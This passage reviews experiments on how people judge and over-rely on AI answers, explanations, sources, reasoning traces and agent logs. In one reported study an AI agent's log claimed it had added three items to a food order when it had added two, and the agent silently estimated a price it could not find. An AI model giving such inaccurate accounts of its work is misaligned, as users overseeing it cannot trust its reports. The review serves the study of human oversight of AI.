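In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. They showed 301 people in the US the answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o gave to academic multiple-choice questions or trivia. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, every answer came with the model's ordinary explanation.

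The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see these numbers. The researchers measured how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one, with both picked at random. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The participants scored about 59 to 60 per cent, and the models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 per cent. The models' probabilities thus contained useful information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

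People also tended to be overconfident in the answers to the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone who knew how accurate chatbots usually are, and expected the same here, would still have overestimated the accuracy of these answers.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with the long explanations and 57 per cent with the briefest replies, a difference too small to suggest that either was better.

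Wording had a strong effect too. People's estimates were lowest when the model said it was "not sure", higher when it said it was "somewhat sure", and highest when it said it was "sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence. In the cases where the phrase happened to match that confidence, people's estimates were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

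People's final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Across these experiments, 82 per cent of people's final answers agreed with the model's. When people chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. For people with no expertise and no way to look things up, accepting the model's answer was a reasonable choice.

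### From one success to the next question

People also judge an answer by how the system has done before. When a language model gets one question right, they have to decide which other questions it is likely to get right.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making this kind of judgement, using questions from 79 sets of test problems. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimate unchanged.

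The researchers trained a program on these responses to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change what people expected on a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change what they expected in arithmetic. It predicted a change after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones.

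These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. In one pair of problems, footballers swapped positions several times and the model had to say where one of them ended up. People who saw a right answer to the first problem became more confident that the model would also solve the second, which had almost the same wording. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the first right and the second wrong.

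Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show that a more capable model can do worse in practice. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user may correctly learn to give the first model only arithmetic. After seeing the second solve a multivariable problem, the user may trust it with all of mathematics and then get wrong answers to single-variable problems.

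They found a hint of this in real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models they tested when the imagined user accepted any answer with at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. It came last when the user required 99 per cent, as someone might when a mistake would be serious. But the gap was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the top model scored 0.392. The expectations in this test also came from the researchers' program, which stood in for real users.

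All eight models in that ranking are long out of date, but even the best models' abilities are still uneven, as their inconsistent answers to the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* show. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) credits Dell'Acqua and colleagues with the phrase "jagged technological frontier", which they coined because GPT-4 did well on some tasks and poorly on others that seemed similar.

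People may struggle to allow for this because they assume that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found no correlation between how difficult mathematics tasks were for people and how well ChatGPT did on them. Participants in its experiments still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance, and their mistaken beliefs persisted after they had seen many of its results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

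### How fast expectations change

A newer experiment measured how people's expectations changed as they used the same AI for different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 US adults three kinds of task in random order. The AI's scripted answers were right on 30 per cent of grammar questions, 60 per cent of travel plans and 90 per cent of questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

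People carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. When their estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same system did all three tasks and its grammar could reasonably count as weak evidence of how well it plans travel. Still, the carry-over shows how a chatbot that is good at fixing sentences could get more credit than it deserves for planning a trip.

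People also changed their minds slowly within each task. The researchers compared these changes with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. How far an estimate should move depends on how firmly the person holds it. To measure this firmness, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one.

Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall to 81 per cent under Bayes' rule. On average, the participants moved only about half as far, which would leave this person at about 85 per cent. Someone who starts with calculator-like expectations could therefore go on underestimating *p* for some time even if they found out about every error, and most chatbot users find out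 about only some.

Expecting the AI to be more accurate made people let it answer more often. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those with more confidence in their own ability were less likely to hand over the task. But people made this choice before they saw the AI's answer, so the experiment measured whether they would delegate a question, not whether they would check a reply.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the workplace. The study surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using AI tools in their jobs. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

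The workers rated their own critical thinking, and they may have misremembered it or had different ideas of what counts as critical thinking. The results are correlations, so they don't show that confidence in AI made anyone think less. People may trust AI more with routine tasks, which need less thought with or without AI. If the AI did those tasks well, thinking less about them may have been a sensible way to save time.

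### Automation bias

Researchers studying aircraft cockpits described uncritical reliance on machines long before chatbots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other information.

The bias can lead to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't mention it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid's wrong advice. Someone who asks a chatbot for the risks in a contract could make an error of omission by overlooking a risk that the reply left out, or an error of commission by acting on a risk that the chatbot made up.

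*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when it contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always correct. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

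Hidden steps can't fully explain this result, because the participants could see from the instruments in front of them when the aid was wrong, without knowing how it worked. A chatbot user often has no such instruments on the screen, so checking takes more effort and people have a better excuse for skipping it.

### Planting wrong answers in a chatbot

Researchers have since tested for errors of commission by planting wrong answers in chatbots. Three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10 cents. An answer like this takes a few seconds to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right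 answer is 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

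The second figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The group without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. A fairer measure is the change in how many questions people got right, which the table shows for the first and third experiments. The figures include questions where people could have used the chatbot but didn't.

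| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Experiment 3, no reward or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Experiment 3, reward and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered people's scores by about 14 percentage points, and right answers raised them by about 25. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77 per cent compared with 65 per cent), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

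The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. This left them less time to check, but they didn't follow more wrong answers. They followed 72.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6 per cent among people with no time limit.

In the third experiment, which involved 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

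In the checking rule, the money raised *L* and the feedback gave people a better idea of *p*. Because the same people received both, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Even with both, they followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw and did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while still thinking about the problem. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they see as particular errors, whereas surrender is a broader habit of depending on the AI's judgement.

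The experiments show that people often adopt wrong answers, but not that they do so without thinking. Someone could think about the bat-and-ball problem, find 10 cents convincing, and agree with the chatbot for the same reason they would have got it wrong alone. Like the rigged-calculator experiments, these didn't vary how much of the working people saw, so they can't show whether hidden steps made people less critical.

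### What people do on the screen

Recording what people do as they work gives some idea of whether they look for errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The tasks were to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and looked at whether it influenced the work people handed in.

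People who relied less on the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit the text they pasted. Those who relied on it more tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information. Asking the chatbot about its own answer takes little effort, but it is often a poor check because whatever caused the first mistake may also affect the second reply.

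These patterns don't show that copying and pasting causes overreliance, since a person who has already decided to trust the chatbot will copy more. The study also encouraged people to depend on the chatbot by requiring them to use it and setting time limits too tight to finish without its help.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely follow the links in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to these pages, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

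These differences may come partly from the questions themselves. Google does not add summaries at random, and a question that a short summary can answer may not need a click anyway. Pew's records also don't show whether the summaries were right or how much a mistake would have mattered. For someone settling a bet about a film, checking the answer may not be worth even the few seconds it takes to open a source.

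## How explanations change reliance on AI

People often skip checking an AI's answer because it takes too much effort. An explanation should reduce that effort by letting them look for flaws in the reasoning without working out the whole answer again. Researchers were testing this idea before chatbots became common. Most early experiments showed people how a program had reached its answer, whereas a chatbot's explanation is usually an argument that the answer is right.

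### A visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in the US estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a program. The program used a formula that added a fixed amount for each feature. The simpler version counted $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while a longer one used eight features. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its prediction. The two versions agreed on nearly every apartment, so the main difference was in what people could see. The rigged-calculator experiments did not vary this.

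The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used a formula to predict apartment prices. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to its predicted price, which was far too high because the formula didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

People who saw the simpler formula best guessed what the program would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the longer formula hidden from them. The program made its largest mistake on the apartment with three bathrooms, where its price was too high, and people who could see a formula corrected that price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people, which scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

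In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that a program would help them. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the program's prediction. Someone who first guessed $1 million, saw a prediction of $1.4 million and settled on $1.2 million had moved halfway. People moved about as far when the program used a simple, visible formula as when it used a long, hidden one. This time, seeing a formula did not make them worse at correcting its large errors.

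The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first had drawn their attention back to it. They tested this on another 800 people by warning half of them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who didn't, as before. With the warning, both groups corrected the price more and did not differ significantly. This fits the distraction theory, but the warning also directed people to the flaw. A product can give such a warning only if it can detect unusual cases.

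### More agreement, right or wrong

Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. Explanations would therefore have improved people's scores even if they had only persuaded people to agree with the AI.

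Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Across three tasks, 1,626 users judged whether beer reviews were positive, judged the same for book reviews, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some users saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

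The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also highlighted phrases that supported its answer. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help when that answer was right, but lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong.

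When a review begins with praise but ends in disappointment, a reader may stop at the praise if the AI highlights it. In the study, highlighting both positive and negative phrases when the AI was unsure led people to agree with its doubtful answers less often, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Having a person choose the phrases, to make the explanations as good as possible, did not significantly help either.

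An exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that its mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, and that learning after each question whether they had been right may have made people more wary.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, another approach is to slow them down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt quick judgements. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and listed the ingredients it had recognised. For a quarter of the meals, its suggestion was wrong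 because it had not recognised the ingredient that people needed to remove.

Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Cognitive forcing took three forms: people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
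|---|---|---|---|
| **Right choice, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right choice when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong choice** | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. Overall scores didn't noticeably improve either, which suggests that people rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. A rough calculation from the averages implies that correct choices fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on the meals where the AI was right.

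Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forms of cognitive forcing, so the experiment does not show whether deciding first works better than waiting. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, their share of correct complete swaps rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not significant.

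The drawbacks for users were less clear than the benefits. Users rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. The paper's claim that people dislike the designs that protect them rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

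### Explanations that make checking easier

Perhaps these explanations failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, much as in the checking rule. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

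One experiment on how explanations change reliance on AI used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half the people also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. It made no difference in the small ones, as the researchers had expected, because people could easily solve those themselves. They had expected it to help in the medium mazes too, but it didn't.

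Further experiments, which brought the total to 731 people, varied the effort and the reward. Some people had to trace the route through the maze from a list of directions, such as left, up and right. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money.

Mazes suit this kind of explanation unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visible error. Explanations in real use can support a wrong answer without containing such an obvious error.

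### Persuasion and verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer, and that its format matters less. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can be enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but one from a film review can't show whether the whole review is positive, because the next paragraph may contradict it.

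The same explanation can also be enough for a person to check one answer but not another. A highlighted route out of a maze proves that there is a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. To check that an exit is the nearest, a person needs to see the routes to the other exits too.

Fok and Weld looked at 29 tasks from earlier studies and asked whether people given an AI's answers and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answers in only five tasks, and people did better than both in all five. People also did better than both in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three they did so even when given the answers without explanations.

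This pattern is striking, but the two researchers themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could already see the studies' results when they did. They also counted successes and failures without combining effect sizes.

| Task | What people saw | How it could reveal a wrong answer | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apartment prices** | The formula | By showing that each bathroom added a fixed amount | Worse in three experiments, no difference in one |
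| **Beer reviews** | Highlighted phrases | Only if people read the rest of the review | Worse |
| **Book reviews** | Highlighted phrases | Only if people read the rest of the review | Better |
| **Logic questions** | A short argument | Only if people tested it against the question | Worse |
| **Meals** | Recognised ingredients and possible swaps | By leaving out an ingredient in the photograph | Unknown, because nobody saw a suggestion without an explanation |
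| **Large mazes** | The highlighted route | By crossing a wall | Better |

The idea fits the mazes, beer reviews and logic questions well. It fits the book reviews less well, because highlighted phrases seemed to help there without proving anything. It also doesn't explain why some explanations did harm, since an explanation that is useless for checking should leave people no worse off unless it also persuades or distracts them.

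People can over-rely on an AI even when they can check its answer. In the meal experiment, they could compare the AI's list with the photograph and see, for example, that the rice was missing. Most still followed the wrong suggestion when they saw it immediately. Some may not have known which ingredients were high in carbohydrates, since people working alone chose correctly only about half the time. Others may never have compared the list with the photograph. The route through a medium maze was also checkable, but it did not reduce overreliance.

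Fok and Weld also question whether it is always a mistake for a user to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. Following the AI is clearly the best policy, but the usual definition counts every wrong answer the person accepts as overreliance. Fok and Weld would instead judge people by whether they followed whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. By that standard, the people pricing ordinary apartments often relied on the program too little, because on average their changes made its predictions less accurate.

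They think an explanation's faithfulness matters less, at least for a single decision. For example, Claude's account of carrying the one was unfaithful but easy to verify.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes how plausible an explanation seems from how useful it is to the reader. A fluent explanation can easily seem plausible without helping anyone find an error.

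In a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its answers, including the wrong ones. Contradictions in the explanations reduced this overreliance. The results were uncertain because each condition had only 16 people.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger follow-up experiment. The researchers asked 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were right, but the researchers didn't tell people this or give them any feedback. They generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Some answers also came with links to three sources, which people could open, but they were asked not to search the web.

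The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

| | Answer only | With an explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta was right** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Theta was wrong** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by about 5. The explanations therefore increased overreliance, but because half the answers were right, people's overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent. If Theta had been wrong more often, the same changes in agreement could have made people less accurate.

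Explanations also made people more confident, whether Theta was right or wrong. When it was wrong, their average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 28 per cent.

Some people also mistake an AI's justification for a description of its hidden computation. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this idea.

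### Two explanations for one wrong answer

One of the questions was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answer is no, but suppose a chatbot says yes. It could support this with a made-up explanation such as:

Brazil is by far the biggest country in South America. It has more people than any of its neighbours, and São Paulo is the continent's largest city.

Everything in this explanation is true, and it makes "yes" sound reasonable. But it never says what share of South Americans live in Brazil, so a reader who wanted to check would have to look up the populations. Another explanation for the same wrong answer could be:

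> Brazil has about 213 million people, while South America as a whole has about 440 million.

This exposes the error. Twice 213 million is 426 million, so Brazil has slightly less than half of the continent's people. The reader still has to trust the figures, but the figures don't need to be exact, because the answer would be yes only if South America had fewer than about 320 million people. A reader could do this check in a few seconds, much like the estimates that would have exposed the rigged calculator's false answers.

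Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million and 430 million, which contradicted that answer. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs. In a third, it wrote that the platypus was the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

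People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not. They therefore usually accepted a wrong answer even when they could see evidence against it. The comparison is uncertain because only three of the 12 questions had contradictory explanations. The researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, so people might have found those three answers less convincing for other reasons.

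### Sources and evidence

Sources were better than explanations at helping people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they opened one and 24.2 per cent if they didn't. Reading the sources probably helped, but people who opened them may also have been more careful in general. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the result might not apply to a chatbot that cites irrelevant pages or invents references.

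A newer experiment made the evidence easier to reach by letting people open two evidence documents in the same window as the task. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and certainty. One group had no further explanation, another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons why the AI was more or less certain. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

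| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used a right verdict** | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| **Used a wrong verdict** | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can see the evidence. But the effect was about the same size as the one Kim and colleagues found, so the two results may not conflict. Reasons for the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4 percentage points, while agreement with Theta's wrong answers rose by about 5 points. Warren and colleagues designed their experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed one this small.

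People used far fewer wrong answers in this experiment than in Kim and colleagues', but the evidence may not be the only reason. They could choose to do more research without deciding that the AI was wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick an answer. People in this experiment also saw a certainty score, which was below 50 per cent for half the claims. They all had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much difference the evidence made.

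The study does show that people will open evidence when it is close at hand. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations seemed to replace some of this reading. In the group without an explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the groups that had one.

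## What happens when users see steps, sources or confidence

Along with an answer, chatbots often show the steps they wrote on the way to it, links to web pages, or a statement of how confident they are. Under the checking rule, steps and sources can reduce the effort a check takes and raise the chance that it finds an error. A confidence rating does neither, but it can help people identify which answers are most likely to be wrong.

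### Reading a reasoning trace

Someone who can't solve a problem might still be able to judge an answer by reading the reasoning behind it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with 125 high school graduates. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

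The researchers divided people into five groups of 25, each with a different display.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| **Full trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| **Argument for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures for the full trace don't fit their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Compared with the answer alone, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 21 points with either the full trace or arguments on both sides, and 6 points with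 the answer alone.

These differences could partly be due to chance, because the groups were small and the main results include no significance tests. People who saw the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is a clearer finding.

People also judged answers less accurately when they thought the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. A clear trace can therefore reassure people falsely, and a trace that is hard to follow may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong.

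In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and its displayed "thinking" changed how much they trusted it and how empathetic they found it. These ratings don't measure whether people would have noticed bad advice.

### Finding the wrong step

Steps should be more useful to readers who know enough to check them. Suppose a bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and the tiles are 6 inches square. The floor measures 60 by 120 inches, or 7,200 square inches. A square foot contains 144 square inches, so dividing by 144 gives 50 square feet. If a chatbot divided by 12 instead, it would get 600, and a reader who could see that step could find the mistake.

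In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 US undergraduates to each judge ten worked solutions to school problems like this one and identify any wrong step. One group read the steps as plain text. The other groups used interactive versions with coloured numbers and buttons for moving through the solution.

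| How the steps appeared | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain text** | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| **Interactive text** | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| **Interactive code-like steps** | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| **Interactive diagram** | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The scores in the first column are easy to overrate, because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error and a student who called all ten wrong would have scored 90 per cent. The second column is better evidence, because students had to find the mistake. The statistics need some caution, since the paper prints the same test result for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, probably by mistake. Every group saw the steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the steps were than an answer alone.

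A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each saw a picture, a short scenario, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in the scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning and asked the workers whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

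People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3 per cent of cases where it included an invented detail, but in only 39.4 per cent of cases where it left out an important step. Some of those reports may have been guesses, since people also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of cases where the reasoning was sound. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning of six models the researchers examined.

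Being asked about errors gave people a reason to look for them, so they might well notice fewer in ordinary use, especially when they like the conclusion. People who agreed more with the AI's verdict tended to report fewer errors, although the correlation was weak.

### Following an agent's log

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching websites and filling in forms, and often keeps a log of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on whether such logs help users find errors. The agent, Magentic-UI, worked in a web browser and showed its plan, actions and screenshots.

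One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three of those six users noticed. In another task, a user believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, when it had added only two.

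The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. People correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52 per cent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at about nine minutes for each wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the written summary. Each display was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences.

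People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But a good plan can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent misreads a price on a website, and a summary of the plan may not show the mistake.

In the third study, a new display based on the checklist helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error with the new display, they were more confident that the agent was right.

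Many users may not read an agent's log at all. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely followed their agents' logs or reasoning traces as the agents worked. They mostly gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the finished result.

### Steps that people can test

Users can test some steps by running them, as well as read them. Suppose a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula that should add a 20 per cent tip to the bill in cell A1. The user can enter 10 in A1 and see whether the result is 12. If the formula is `=A1*0.2`, the result will be 2, and the user will know the formula is wrong without having to understand it.

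A test covers only the numbers someone tries, though. The formula `=A1+2` also turns 10 into 12, but it turns 50 into 52 instead of 60. A second test or a look at the formula would expose this. A user who doesn't understand the steps can't check the formula by reading it, but can still test it if they already know the right result for at least one case.

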